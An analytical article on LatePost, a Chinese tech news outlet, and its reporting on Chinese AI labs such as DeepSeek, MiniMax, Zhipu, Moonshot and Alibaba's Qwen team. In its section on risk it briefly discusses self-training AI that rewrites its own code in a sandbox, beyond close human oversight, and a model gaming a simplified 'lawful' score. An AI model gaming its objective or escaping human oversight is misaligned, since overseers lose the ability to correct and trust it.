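# LatePost (晚点LatePost) and its reporting on China's AI labs

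## What LatePost is and how it works

LatePost (晚点LatePost) is a Chinese business and technology news outlet. 晚点 means "delayed" and is used on station boards for late trains. The outlet publishes mainly through a public account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, where users read and share articles. Its reporters cover China's big internet companies and AI companies. They write long features and exclusives, often based on unnamed sources, and publish long on-the-record interviews with founders. LatePost also produces a daily news brief and a podcast, LateTalk (晚点聊).

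### Ownership and newsroom

Caijing owns a minority stake in LatePost, chief editor Huang Junjie said in an interview with Telum Media, which keeps a database of journalists in Asia (*Telum Talks To... Huang Junjie, Chief Editor / Partner, LatePost*). Caijing is a Beijing business magazine, launched in 1998, whose record of critical reporting is unusual in the Chinese press. Huang did not say who owns the rest of LatePost. His title, chief editor and partner, may mean that senior journalists hold some of it. Readers of LatePost's stories about ByteDance or Alibaba therefore can't tell from the interview whether people with a stake in either company have also invested in the outlet.

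Huang said LatePost "initially focused on Big Tech in China". By the time of the interview, he thought companies such as Tencent, Alibaba and Meituan had spread into so much of the economy that his reporters had to follow them into other industries. He had 14 reporters and editors then and expected several more within weeks. The interview is undated, but Huang talked about stock market listings and never mentioned AI, so it probably predates the chatbot boom, and 14 is a poor guide to the newsroom's present size. Huang had worked in journalism for more than a decade. According to Telum Media's *LatePost appoints new Chief Editor (Beijing)*, he was chief writer at the business magazine CBN Weekly, a founding member of the technology site ifanr and a co-founder of the news site Qdaily.

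For Huang, the hard part of news work on any platform is to "break the news that matters". He told Telum Media that his team edits every story well and judges it by its own standard, not by page views. He still gives more weight to page views on WeChat than to those on a website or news aggregator, because most WeChat users reach an article through a link from a friend or a group chat, and he thinks people share only what they consider valuable or important. These positions are slightly in tension, since an editor who believes that sharing tracks importance has a reason to watch the numbers, and a scoop about a famous company tends to be shared widely. Huang was also describing his own publication to a trade outlet, so whether LatePost's exclusives later proved correct is a better test of quality than his word.

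WeChat limits how many posts an account can publish in a day. Huang named this as a main obstacle to building a news organisation there, along with the difficulty of making money. Because of the limit, an outlet can't run a stream of short items as a news website does. It has to use its posts for a few big pieces and bundle the small ones, which is roughly what LatePost did. One August it started a daily brief, 晚点早知道, which at first covered companies going public, with plans to add other industries and to publish outside WeChat too. Huang thought many financial news stories were "either too long or too boring". He gave no figures for income, but podcast sponsorship is one visible source.

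### Similar outlets, and the law on news

Caixin has a similar background. Hu Shuli, who had earlier founded Caijing, started Caixin in 2009 as a private media group, and it is known for investigative reporting. Its editor-in-chief, Wang Shuo, was previously managing editor of Caijing, according to his Caixin biography. Caixin covers the economy and public policy broadly, while LatePost focuses on companies.

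36Kr is a commercial technology-media company that writes for startups and their investors. Its sub-brand Waves (暗涌) focuses on investors. Waves, not LatePost, published the two long interviews with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, in 2023 and 2024. Tencent News belongs to Tencent, which also builds AI models, so its journalists interview their owner's competitors. The investment firm Shixiang runs Overseas Unicorn (海外独角兽), which publishes research and interviews about the kind of company an investor might want to buy into.

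A long interview with a founder looks much the same in all of these places, and citations often don't say which one it came from. *对话的力量* ("The Power of Dialogue"), a Fudan University report on Chinese podcasts (Li, 2025), draws on an interview with Yang Zhilin, the founder of the startup Moonshot AI, but its footnote gives only the episode title. A reader cannot tell from the note which show recorded the interview, let alone whether the show's owner competes with Yang.

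Chinese law also restricts who may gather news. The Cyberspace Administration of China's Provisions for the Administration of Internet News Information Services, in force since June 2017, require a licence for anyone who supplies news online, including through public accounts. "News" here covers reports and commentary on public affairs, including politics, the economy, the military and diplomacy, and on sudden events in society. Only established news organisations, companies they control and bodies under the propaganda authorities can get a licence to gather and publish original news, and private capital may not take part in the gathering. Caijing's minority stake alone would not make LatePost a company controlled by a news organisation.

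It is harder to say how much this restricts a technology outlet in practice. A story about a product launch or a funding round is a borderline case under the definition, and public accounts have published stories that fall much more clearly within it. *Finding a Niche With Innovative Stories* (Fang, 2021) describes the account Shou Lou Chu, whose founder had worked for the newspaper Southern Weekly and the state-owned site Jiemian. In July 2018 it published "The Vaccine King", an investigation that exposed breaches of safety standards at a major vaccine maker. Li found a similar arrangement among podcasts. Former journalists run some of the well-known shows without official news-gathering credentials but keep their professional habits, and Li's team calls the result "quasi-professional". The restriction probably affects which subjects an outlet like LatePost chooses, because companies are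 safer to write about than the officials who regulate them.

### The AI companies and a few terms

Much of LatePost's AI coverage concerns independent startups founded to build large AI models: Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, MiniMax, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI. Unlike them, DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a computer-driven hedge fund founded by Liang Wenfeng. LatePost also covers the AI teams inside big technology companies. ByteDance makes the assistant Doubao and was reportedly preparing a personal agent for it under the codename Spell (Wu, 2026, *ByteDance’s Doubao reportedly preparing personal AI agent*). Alibaba makes the Qwen models and Tencent the Hunyuan models. These companies release new work at a fast pace. In spring 2026, a single weekly digest from the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu covered new work from DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen (Zhihu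 Frontier, *From DeepSeek V4 to Kimi K2.6*).

These companies' founders constantly use three terms. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Founders use the term in different senses, so readers can learn little from a prediction that AGI will arrive by some year unless the speaker has said what would count as AGI.

A *scaling law* is the regular improvement of a model as its size, its training data and the computing power behind it increase. Researchers often write the part that depends on size as

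L = E + A / N^α

where L is the model's error in predicting text, N is the number of adjustable values inside it (its parameters, or weights), E is a floor that no increase in size removes, and A and α are constants that they measure by experiment. If α is one third, doubling the size cuts the removable part of the error by about a fifth, and the next doubling cuts a fifth of what is left. Progress is therefore predictable, and each further step costs more than the last, which is why founders argue so much about whether to keep paying for it.

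An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Outsiders can examine such a model directly, which they can't do with a model that a company offers only through its own app or servers.

### LateTalk

LatePost started its podcast, LateTalk, as a general business show. Telum Media's launch notice, *LatePost rolls out LateTalk*, listed the show's subjects as the internet industry, business profiles, technology and consumption, and named Honghao Gao as a co-host. Cheng Manqi, LatePost's head of technology reporting, now hosts episodes on AI, with guests from research and from companies. In episode 108, the computer scientist Ma Yi discussed the history of intelligence and called DNA the earliest large model.

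The show goes out on Xiaoyuzhou, a leading Chinese podcast app. Li found that the average episode on the app lasts 59 minutes and that 61.5% of users listen to an episode to the end. Office professionals make up 45% of the app's audience and students 29%. The same team searched the app for 16 AI keywords and found 1,625 closely related episodes, with surges after ChatGPT, OpenAI's video generator Sora and DeepSeek's open release. Xiaoyuzhou supplied the data and worked on the study with Fudan, so this favorable picture of its users comes partly from the company itself. Still, an audience willing to finish long episodes helps explain how a business outlet can devote one to the inner workings of a neural network.

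Episode 163, of 30 April 2026, covered DeepSeek V4, a model released only days before. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each new token, a step called attention works out which earlier tokens matter, using a stored record of every earlier token. On a very long text, this record becomes enormous, and so does the work of searching it. V4 combines two methods to reduce both. Compressed sparse attention merges the records of neighbouring tokens into fewer entries, and a small scoring component, the "lightning indexer", then selects which entries the model examines in full. Heavily compressed attention compresses the record much further, giving the model a coarse view of the text that takes little computation.

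Another change is to the path between the model's layers. In an ordinary model, each layer adds its output to one running signal. Hyper-connections replace that signal with several parallel ones, and the model learns a matrix that mixes them at every layer. If each mixing step enlarges the signal by 10%, it grows about 300-fold over 60 layers. DeepSeek's version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), allows only matrices with no negative entries in which every row and every column adds up to one. Each new signal is then a weighted average of the old ones, so mixing alone cannot enlarge it. The product of two such matrices is another of the same kind, so this holds over any number of layers. To get a matrix into this form, the Sinkhorn procedure divides each row by its sum, then each column by its sum, and repeats until all the sums are one.

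V4 also saves memory on its "experts", sub-networks of which only a few run for each token. It stores each of their weights in four bits (FP4), while a common format uses 16. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so DeepSeek simulated this coarse rounding during training to teach the model to work with it.

Engineers outside DeepSeek had to deal with most of this at once. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) announced software that could run and further train V4 from launch day, with systems built for its hybrid sparse attention, mHC and four-bit expert weights. The team measured speed by giving the model a 30,000-token stretch of the novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. The technical guide *Primers • DeepSeek V4* lists the same components and adds Muon, the procedure that adjusted the weights during training.

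Anyone with the files can therefore check what a podcast guest says about V4's attention or number format. But no one can tell from the finished weights whether DeepSeek used Muon to train them. On that, and on how smoothly the training went or what it cost, a guest from outside the company can only repeat DeepSeek's account.

Episode 167 was sponsored by its guest's company. The guest was Yang Linfeng, co-founder and chief executive of Onion Academy, which teaches school subjects through animated lessons of five to eight minutes. The show notes, which traeai's *Episode 167* reproduces in translation, disclose the sponsorship in one sentence between the introduction and the names of the guest and host: "This episode is sponsored by Onion Academy." The disclosure is easy to find in the notes, but people who only listen to the episode depend on the host to mention it.

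The warm introduction presents Yang as someone who has never chased trends and Onion Academy as more of a "learning company" than an education company, a description Cheng repeated in a comment pinned under the episode. The conversation wasn't pure advertising, though. Its timeline includes the objection that self-study suits only a minority of children, and Yang said the gain from using AI to produce lessons was a modest 20 to 30%. But the timeline also includes a comparison of Onion Academy with rivals such as Yuanfudao, and the sponsor's chief executive was the only guest.

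Other Chinese podcasters are divided over commercial influence on their shows. The 1,540 hosts Li surveyed strongly agreed that they try to stay independent, averaging 4.48 out of 5. They averaged only 2.89 on whether they try to keep commercial deals from influencing their content, and their answers varied widely. LateTalk's position is more delicate than most because its host also runs technology coverage in a newsroom that reports on companies, so it is worth checking for a sponsorship disclosure before quoting a chief executive from the show.

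## What AI founders told LatePost

Founders often give interviews close to a product launch or a financing round. The interviews are good evidence of the arguments founders want investors, staff and customers to hear at the time, but not, on their own, of what the company did. They sometimes contain promises that outsiders can check later.

An interview with Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, shows why the occasion matters. In December 2025 he told Lawrence Burns, an investment manager at the British fund Scottish Mortgage, that China's best models reached about 95% of the performance of the top American ones at a tenth of the cost. Scottish Mortgage then took part in MiniMax's Hong Kong share offering. Burns later interviewed Yan for the podcast *Invest in Progress*, as the Chinese outlet Zimubang reported in *闫俊杰最新访谈* ("Yan Junjie's latest interview", 2026). Burns's questions were reasonable,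 but his fund had already invested in the company.

The only founder interview on AGI, scaling or products that is probably LatePost's is a conversation with Yan from about January 2025. There is no confirmed LatePost interview with Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, Zhang Peng of Zhipu, Wang Xiaochuan of Baichuan, Jiang Daxin of StepFun or Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI, though LatePost may well have talked to some of them. Many of the founders' statements now in circulation first appeared elsewhere, and it takes some work to distinguish them from statements made to LatePost.

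### Users or better models

Yan warned against applying the logic of the mobile internet to AI and called daily active users (DAU) a "vanity metric". Both remarks probably come from LatePost's interview. Turing Post, an English-language AI newsletter, repeats his argument that more users don't make a better AI product, but doesn't name the outlet where he made it.

A short-video app uses every swipe to improve its recommendations, so each new user makes them slightly better for everyone else, which attracts more users. This made it sensible for mobile internet companies to buy users with advertising and leave profit for later.

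There are good reasons to doubt that this works for a chatbot. A swipe clearly shows whether a user likes a video, but a request for a dinner recipe contains little that could teach a model to repair a program. Each answer also uses computing power, so serving many free users can leave less for training. And a company can raise its DAU through advertising without improving the model. These doubts are weaker for products whose use produces a clear signal, such as a coding tool that can record whether the programmer kept the suggested change.

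Other MiniMax executives made the same argument around the company's results for 2025. Its chief operating officer, Eric Wu, said the big Chinese companies might care most about DAU, while MiniMax cared more about whether it could define a new generation of intelligence. The head of product proposed a simpler measure, which models users are willing to pay for. Both remarks are in Longport's *When the model begins to grow into a platform*. So Yan's view was the company's position, although MiniMax has far fewer users than ByteDance and therefore an obvious reason to play down user numbers.

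Yang Zhilin took a different view in his much-translated February 2024 interview, which was with the investor-run Overseas Unicorn, not LatePost. Yang argued that AI is essentially a pile of scaling laws, and that today's problems would disappear if a model could take in a billion tokens at once. A model with that much memory could adapt to each user by keeping the whole history of their conversations. He treated AGI and the product as equally important goals, and he expected user data to eventually bring larger gains than bigger base models.

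The two founders' views were closer than this suggests. Yang conceded that the base model still mattered far more than user data in language models, and that each new generation made most of the previous generation's user data useless, but he was betting that this would change.

### How interviews lose their publisher

In January 2025 MiniMax released four models in ten days. One family, MiniMax-01, was the company's first open release. Yan said at the time that, given a second chance, MiniMax would have released its models openly from the start. KrASIA's *Forget the price wars* quotes the remark from "a recent interview" without naming the interviewer. The remark may well come from LatePost's conversation with him, since the month matches, but the date alone doesn't confirm it.

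Yan also said that he fears models that surpass people, in a talk with Luo Yonghao, a Chinese entrepreneur and talk-show host, about a month before MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026. The warning about mobile-internet logic came roughly eleven months before that talk. Readers can easily attribute either remark to the wrong conversation when a profile gives it without an outlet or a date.

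Combining the two interviews changes the meaning of both. At the start of 2025, Yan was explaining why a startup with a new open model should ignore the usual measure of success. When he met Luo, he was weeks away from selling shares to the public, and those shares rose 109% on their first day, according to Turing Post. Crediting all of his remarks to LatePost suggests that its reporters got him to discuss the dangers of AI, and there is no sign that they did.

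Yang's interviews have the same problem. In July 2025 he compared building models to climbing a snow-covered mountain, where each stretch reveals a new view and new problems, and said he was after the climb itself. The Taiwanese outlet Newtalk used the passage a year later in *中「月之暗面」開源模型Kimi震撼全球！* (2026), a profile of Yang, but credited it only to a Chinese podcast. That could be LateTalk or any of dozens of other shows that interview AI founders. Zhang Peng's conversations with the investor site Xueqiu and the interviewer Zhang Xiaojun are easier to attribute because their hosts are known, and neither belongs to LatePost.

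On 11 July 2026 Zhipu's founder, the Tsinghua University professor Tang Jie, issued what the press called an internal letter. The technology site TMTPost credited LatePost in a short item on the letter, *智谱唐杰内部信称将开启Touch High（摸高）计划* (2026). The same evening 36Kr published the text in *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* ("Zhipu founder Tang Jie issues internal letter", 2026) and described the news as its own exclusive. Tang addressed the letter to everyone at Zhipu and to "partners" who care about the future of AI, so he evidently expected outsiders to read it. As evidence, the letter is close to a founder interview, though without an interviewer's questions.

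### AGI and scaling

In their 2026 statements, none of the founders gave a date for AGI or a test for recognising it. Yan told Burns that Chinese and American models were both still in the early stages of progress towards AGI. He also said that AGI should belong to everyone and not to one company, country or organisation, according to Yang Liang's report for DoNews, *MiniMax创始人闫俊杰：将一直开源直到实现AGI* (2026). Tang said that machines had learned to see and hear and were now beginning to understand and reason, and that AGI came next.

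Tang said that over the next two years Zhipu would pursue a plan called "Touch High", which puts AGI research ahead of short-term income. The first part is long tasks. Tang wants a model to take a goal such as designing a new cancer drug, break it into thousands of smaller jobs and keep learning throughout the project. The second is groups of specialised agents that divide up work and check each other's code. The third is self-training, in which models generate their own data by competing with one another, because good human-written data is running out.

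Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, presented nearly the same list at a forum in Changsha that November. *张鹏：AI大模型正加速迈向具备泛化能力的通用智能* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) covered his speech for the Hunan news site Rednet. The repetition suggests that the list was an established company plan, so the speech adds little independent support to the letter.

Tang can more easily afford to turn away from short-term income because of an earlier commercial bet on coding. Zhipu began shifting resources into coding in early 2025. Tang reasoned that DeepSeek's R1 model had more or less ended the exploration of chat as a form of AI, and that agents would need coding and reasoning abilities. By March 2026, Zhipu was selling access to its models at a rate of 1.7 billion yuan a year, 60 times the rate a year earlier, 36Kr reported.

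Yan's argument about scaling starts with MiniMax's shortage of advanced chips. The company can't get as many as American labs can, so it has to get more out of each one. He argued that this affects training as well as prices, because of how reinforcement learning works. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Each attempt is a full run of the model, so if runs cost a tenth as much, the same budget covers ten times as many attempts. Yan thinks MiniMax could one day have the world's largest reinforcement learning operation and reach the frontier that way.

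The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how much the model improves. If more attempts bring diminishing returns, as larger models do, ten times the attempts will bring far less than ten times the improvement. American labs can also make their models cheaper to run, and they have more chips.

Yan gave Burns no new figure for the performance gap, but said that the last 5% might be much harder to close than the first 95%, and that both sides had improved at about the same speed over the past three years. These remarks are less optimistic than the slogan of 95% at a tenth of the cost, since the gap doesn't close if both sides improve at the same speed.

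It is also unclear what the percentage measures. If it meant reliability on each step of a task, a small gap would matter a lot. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step job without a mistake about 82% of the time. A model 95% as reliable, which gets each step right 94% of the time, does so about 29% of the time.

In February 2026, Kai-Fu Lee focused more on customers in a programme from the state broadcaster China Media Group. *Changjian JIANG in Conversation with Kaifu LEE* (2026), published by a Fudan University institute, presents 2026 as "Year Zero" for companies using teams of AI agents, with the greatest value coming from sales to businesses.

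### Risk

No founder's remark about catastrophic risk or alignment can be traced to LatePost. This finding rests on only one probable interview, so it is very weak evidence about whether LatePost's reporters ask about the subject. Without such a remark, LatePost's reporting isn't evidence that Chinese founders worry about losing control of AI, or that they don't.

Founders have discussed safety elsewhere. In the fourth part of his plan, which covers safety, Tang wrote that safety constraints have to become stronger as capabilities grow. He promised resources on the scale of ten billion, presumably yuan, for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a model's internal activity how it reaches a decision. *National Business Daily* described the commitment in *“巨浪已来”，智谱创始人唐杰内部信曝光* (2026).

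If the figure is in yuan, it is about six times what Zhipu's model-access business would earn in a year at its March rate. Few companies would promise that much for research with no direct product. But "resources" could include computing power that Zhipu would have bought anyway, and the newspaper gives no schedule for the spending. The promise would be much more believable if Zhipu listed the spending separately in its accounts or regularly published interpretability research.

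The plan's self-training part makes its safety part more urgent. Tang wants to let the system rewrite its own code inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, so that the pace of improvement no longer depends on human engineers, who are also the people who would notice if something went wrong. Tang's answer is the sandbox and better interpretability, but the interpretability work is still at the research stage.

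Zhang said in Changsha that superintelligence should advance together with "superalignment", which means keeping systems more capable than people in line with human intentions. He also wanted ethics and law written into the model's value function, the part of a learning system that estimates how good a situation is. But most laws and ethical rules need interpretation, and a model trained on a simplified score for "lawful" behavior may learn to get a high score without following the law. Rednet's report doesn't describe a way to avoid this.

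### What MiniMax did afterwards

MiniMax's accounts allow a partial test of Yan's view that user numbers shouldn't come first. The company had revenue of $79 million in 2025, according to the machine-written summary of its results call in *MINIMAX Full-Year 2025 Earnings Live Broadcast*. Yan is thought to have called DAU a vanity metric that year, but the company's own AI products still brought in $53 million, about two thirds of the total. Its open platform brought in nearly $26 million, and platform revenue grew 198%, compared with 143% for the products.

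Yan said annualised revenue had passed $800 million by August 2026, with more than 80% from business customers. An annualised figure projects recent income over a full year, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2025 total, and the two sets of revenue categories may not match exactly. The shift towards business customers is still too large for these differences to explain.

This fits what Yan said, but it doesn't prove his principle was the cause. Zhipu's sales of model access also rose sharply, so MiniMax may have just followed demand. The product side may not have shrunk either, since a fifth of $800 million is $160 million, three times what MiniMax's own products earned in 2025. Advertising budgets and internal growth targets would be a better test because they would show whether MiniMax passed up users it could have gained through advertising.

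Yan has remained enthusiastic about open models, at least in public. In July 2026, with MiniMax's shares about 22% below their first-day close, he wrote to staff that he would set aside shares worth 1% of the company to support open-source developers. He promised another 4% to long-serving staff over four years and said he would take no pay until AGI arrived. In November he told Burns that MiniMax intended to keep releasing open models until AGI arrived.

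The open-model promise could cost MiniMax revenue. Most of its income comes from business customers, who may download a model and run it without paying MiniMax. Yan's answer is to make MiniMax's own service so cheap that few will bother. His promises about open models and pay both expire when AGI is achieved, and he hasn't said how that would be determined.

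## What LatePost reported from unnamed sources

Readers can't judge sources that LatePost doesn't name, so they have to check the claim itself. The company may later confirm it in a statement or a regulatory filing, or another outlet may get the same facts from its own sources. If the claim is about a future event, readers can see whether it happens. A second outlet that only cites LatePost adds no evidence, because its report is wrong if LatePost's is.

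Such repetition can be hard to spot. In a short item on a resignation at Alibaba, TechNode (2026) attributed the news to "people familiar with the matter", which sounds like original reporting. The only source listed at the end is LatePost, so these people were presumably LatePost's sources.

### DeepSeek's organisation and money

LatePost published a long feature on how DeepSeek works on 1 April 2026, according to Trivium China's *DeepSeek runs a radically different AI lab* (2026). LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), an English summary of the feature, describes a flat company of about 200 people. Liang Wenfeng had no deputy, and the research team of just over 100 had two levels, Liang and everyone else. Most staff went home between 6 and 7 pm, and nobody recorded their hours. Liang thought that people do good work for at most six to eight hours a day, and that tired researchers waste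 computing time.

LatePost wrote that DeepSeek's V4 model might come out in April, after an optimistic plan for mid-February had slipped. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Flagship AI Model a Year After Breakthrough* (2026) reported that DeepSeek released preview versions on 24 April. This is only weak evidence of LatePost's reliability, since rumours of an imminent release had circulated for months and LatePost had only said "may".

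LatePost also named four core researchers who had left DeepSeek, but reported that there had been no group exodus. DeepSeek's technical report on V4 later listed ten former employees among nearly 300 contributors, as KrASIA noted in *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures*. That is about 3%, which supports LatePost's claim that there was no exodus. But LatePost's sources had put DeepSeek's staff at 200, well below the number of contributors. Interns, outside collaborators and the ten former employees may explain part of the difference, or DeepSeek may have been larger than the sources thought.

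Other parts of the feature vary in reliability. LatePost found that more than 70% of 172 researchers behind DeepSeek's models were under 30. Readers can check that count because DeepSeek's papers list their contributors. LatePost also presented DeepSeek as the only leading AI lab in the world that doesn't overwork, and put the working week at Google, OpenAI, xAI and ByteDance at 70 to 80 hours. That comparison is less reliable, because a person at DeepSeek would know the hours there but not at every other lab.

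LatePost reported that DeepSeek had never taken outside money, and that Liang had started work on a company valuation because employees had begun to ask what their shares and options were worth now that rivals were going public. The feature also said that he had briefly met investors in 2023 and asked them to accept a cap on their returns, and that none had invested. Three weeks after the feature, Bloomberg reported that Tencent and Alibaba were in talks to invest, according to the news list in LabIndex's *DeepSeek*.

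Other newsrooms found out the size of the deal. SiliconANGLE's *China's DeepSeek reportedly raises $7.4B in funding at $50B+ valuation* (2026) credited the figure of more than 50 billion yuan to The Information and the *Wall Street Journal*. A month later, Anhui Korrun, a listed luggage maker whose subsidiary had invested indirectly, confirmed the size in a filing. According to Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026), the filing put the amount raised at about 50 billion yuan and DeepSeek's value at more than 350 billion yuan, including the new money. Regulators can punish a listed company for a false filing, so this is much stronger evidence than another anonymous source would be.

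Caijing, a minority owner of LatePost, covered DeepSeek's second funding round. It has its own reporters, so its scoops shouldn't count towards LatePost's record. One investor told Caijing that investors had wanted to put more than 100 billion yuan into the first round, about twice what DeepSeek took, according to Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Restarts Paused Second Fundraiser at Pre-Money Valuation of USD74.1 Billion*. By October the second round had reached nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

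### Liang Wenfeng's own words

Liang gave his two long interviews to Waves, not LatePost. Waves reporter Yu published the first, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023), on 23 May 2023, the month High-Flyer named its new AI company DeepSeek. When Yu interviewed him again in July 2024, Liang said that he had no short-term plans to raise money and that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips. Comparing that interview with LatePost's feature, published less than two years later, shows how much his rivals' stock market listings had changed his position.

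In July 2026 a long transcript of remarks attributed to Liang spread online. The Next Web's *DeepSeek's founder says his workers have no KPIs and no overtime* said that Tencent Technology had obtained it, and described the audience as DeepSeek's staff. Most other accounts describe a meeting with investors. *DeepSeek's Normally Boring CEO Is Reportedly Spiraling After Supposed Leak* (Pearl, 2026) said that a Tencent-owned publication had apparently posted the remarks, that a link to them no longer worked, and that an English version remained on GitHub as an unauthenticated file. The newsletter Sinocism translated another version, which Guiji Guancha Pro (2026) had posted on the Chinese portal NetEase on 23 July. None of these accounts connects LatePost with the transcript.

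Two days later, DeepSeek told prospective investors that it was pausing its second funding round, Fan and Li reported for Bloomberg in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (2026). Liang was reportedly unhappy about the posts, but Bloomberg hadn't confirmed that they were authentic, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Pauses Funding Round After Viral Comments on US-China AI Competition* (2026). His reaction doesn't show that they were, because a founder could be just as angry about a forgery. Still, the pause made Kyle Chan, an analyst at the Brookings Institution, less sceptical of the transcript.

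The speaker in the transcript says that DeepSeek has no overtime, as LatePost had reported in the spring. The match is weak evidence for either account, because anyone who invented a transcript in July could have read LatePost's feature first.

### A pay figure that ByteDance disputed

Guo Daya, a core author of DeepSeek's R1 model, was one of the four researchers LatePost had named. On 16 April 2026, LatePost reported from unnamed sources that ByteDance had hired him. His total pay could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year, depending on the value of his stock options, according to *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026), a Bloomberg item that relayed the report.

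The same day, Li Liang, a vice president at ByteDance's Douyin Group, denied "online rumors" of an annual salary near 100 million yuan, Yicai Global (2026) reported. He said everyone who joins Seed, ByteDance's AI research team, gets cash plus options in ByteDance and Doubao that vest over four years, and that nobody gets special conditions. Yicai Global's item doesn't mention LatePost, but an article on the website of the brokerage Futu links the denial to LatePost's report by placing it directly after.

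Li denied that Guo's *salary* was 100 million yuan, but didn't dispute that Guo had joined. LatePost, at least as Bloomberg relayed it, had described total pay that depended on options, so both accounts could be true. For example, if Guo received 10 million yuan a year in cash and options worth 360 million yuan that vest over four years, his pay would average 100 million yuan a year and still fit the standard structure Li described. The true figure could equally be much lower. ByteDance's shares don't trade publicly, so even people who know how many options Guo received could disagree about what they are worth.

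LatePost's report on the hire therefore looks sound, but its pay figure remains unproven. None of the other LatePost reports covered here turned out to be plainly false. That is mildly encouraging, but foreign outlets and translators mostly pick up stories about big events, so they would probably not have covered a small scoop that came to nothing.

### Alibaba's Qwen team

Shortly after midnight on 4 March 2026, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, announced on X that he was stepping down. LatePost published an exclusive that day on the background to his departure, which Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead* translated at length. LatePost said that Lin had resigned the previous afternoon and that Yu Bowen had left too. Yu was the head of post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into a useful assistant.

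LatePost also reported that Alibaba planned to split up Lin's team, which handled most stages of building a model itself, from the first training run to its own computing infrastructure. There would be separate teams for pre-training, post-training, text, multimodal work and other functions, and Lin would have fewer responsibilities. Over the previous year, Lin had argued for integrating these stages more tightly. LatePost concluded that the plan was probably related to his exit.

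Some later coverage repeated LatePost's claims without independently confirming them. Pan and Chen, reporting for Reuters, cited Lin's own post for his resignation but only LatePost for Yu's. CnTechPost's *Alibaba's top AI scientist resigns as Qwen team faces restructuring* (2026) cited LatePost for the plan to split the team.

36Kr's reporters confirmed the 3 March resignation through their own sources, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*. They also described the split and said that the new units would merge with Alibaba's existing image and speech teams. At an emergency meeting with staff on 4 March, Alibaba's chief talent officer, Jiang Fang, admitted that the company hadn't communicated "this organizational change" well enough. So the reorganisation was real, although Alibaba's leaders called it an expansion and denied that infighting was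 behind it.

LatePost wrote that Zhou Hao, a former Google DeepMind researcher, would take over Yu's job. 36Kr found that many employees expected this, but that Zhou's exact role was still under discussion.

Alibaba told staff in a letter the next day that it would set up a task force to speed up work on its models. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, would coordinate it with two senior technology executives, according to Reuters' *Alibaba forms task force to boost AI development after Qwen chief's exit* (2026). The letter is consistent with LatePost's account of Alibaba taking more central control of its models. It doesn't explain why Lin left, and only Lin can confirm that. LatePost also reported that some executives called the Qwen 3.5 model a "half-finished product", but no filing or later event is likely to show whether they did.

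LatePost's reporting on Tencent is harder to check. LatePost reported in the Qwen article that Tencent had put model training and its computing infrastructure under one manager, Yao Shunyu, and in the DeepSeek feature that Yao had hired Wang Bingxuan, a core author of DeepSeek's first language model, in late 2025. KrASIA's item on the V4 report lists Tencent among the companies that DeepSeek's researchers joined. But a list of departures in a technical report doesn't normally include where people went, so KrASIA may have taken this from earlier press reports, including LatePost's.

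### The 2024 price war

The best-known account of how Chinese companies came to slash AI model prices in May 2024 comes from Yu's second interview with Liang. That month DeepSeek released an open-weight model, V2, that cost 1 yuan per million tokens to run. Waves estimated that this was about a seventieth of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

The saving came from two changes to the model's design. V2 used multi-head latent attention, which compresses the model's stored record of earlier tokens to between 5% and 13% of its size in the usual design, so one chip could serve more customers at once. Like V4, V2 also ran only a few of its experts for each token, which reduced the computation.

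Liang said that Zhipu cut a price five days later, but only on an entry-level product. The price war really began, he said, when ByteDance lowered the price of its flagship model to match DeepSeek's, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed. He said that DeepSeek still made a small profit at that price, while the big companies had much higher costs and were paying to win users, as they had in the early internet years.

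Outsiders could examine V2's design but not ByteDance's costs, and Liang, a competitor, was guessing at those costs. LatePost's reporters cover most of the companies involved, but no finding about the causes or costs of the price war can be traced to them.

### Startup funding, and Moonshot's $2 billion

Liang also told Yu that two or three of the six other large-model startups might survive, since all of them were burning money. Moonshot's funding history shows how uneven the next two years were. The figures up to December 2025 come from the investor-data site Sacra, and those for early 2026 from Long Yue's *报道：月之暗面启动新一轮融资* ("Report: Moonshot starts a new funding round", 2026) in the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The July figures are from ChinaTechNews' *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline gives the valuation in Singapore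 dollars.

| Date | Raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | $1 billion, led by Alibaba | $2.5 billion |
| Mid-2024 | $300 million | about $3.3 billion |
| December 2025 | $500 million | $4.3 billion |
| January and February 2026 | $1.9 billion in three rounds | $10 billion, rising to about $18 billion |
| May 2026 | about $2 billion | above $20 billion |
| July 2026 | $3.5 billion | $35 billion |

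Moonshot's value grew by less than a third between mid-2024 and the end of 2025, then rose eightfold in about seven months. Revenue was growing fast, but the stock market probably helped too. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, which gave investors public prices to compare Moonshot with. Long reported that Zhipu was worth about $80 billion and MiniMax about $20 billion by June.

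LatePost was probably among the Chinese outlets that reported Moonshot's May funding round, but the English-language coverage doesn't credit it by name. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard cited "mainland media" in reporting that Moonshot was "on the verge of closing" a $2 billion round at a valuation above $20 billion, and that the venture arm of the food delivery company Meituan was leading the round with $200 million.

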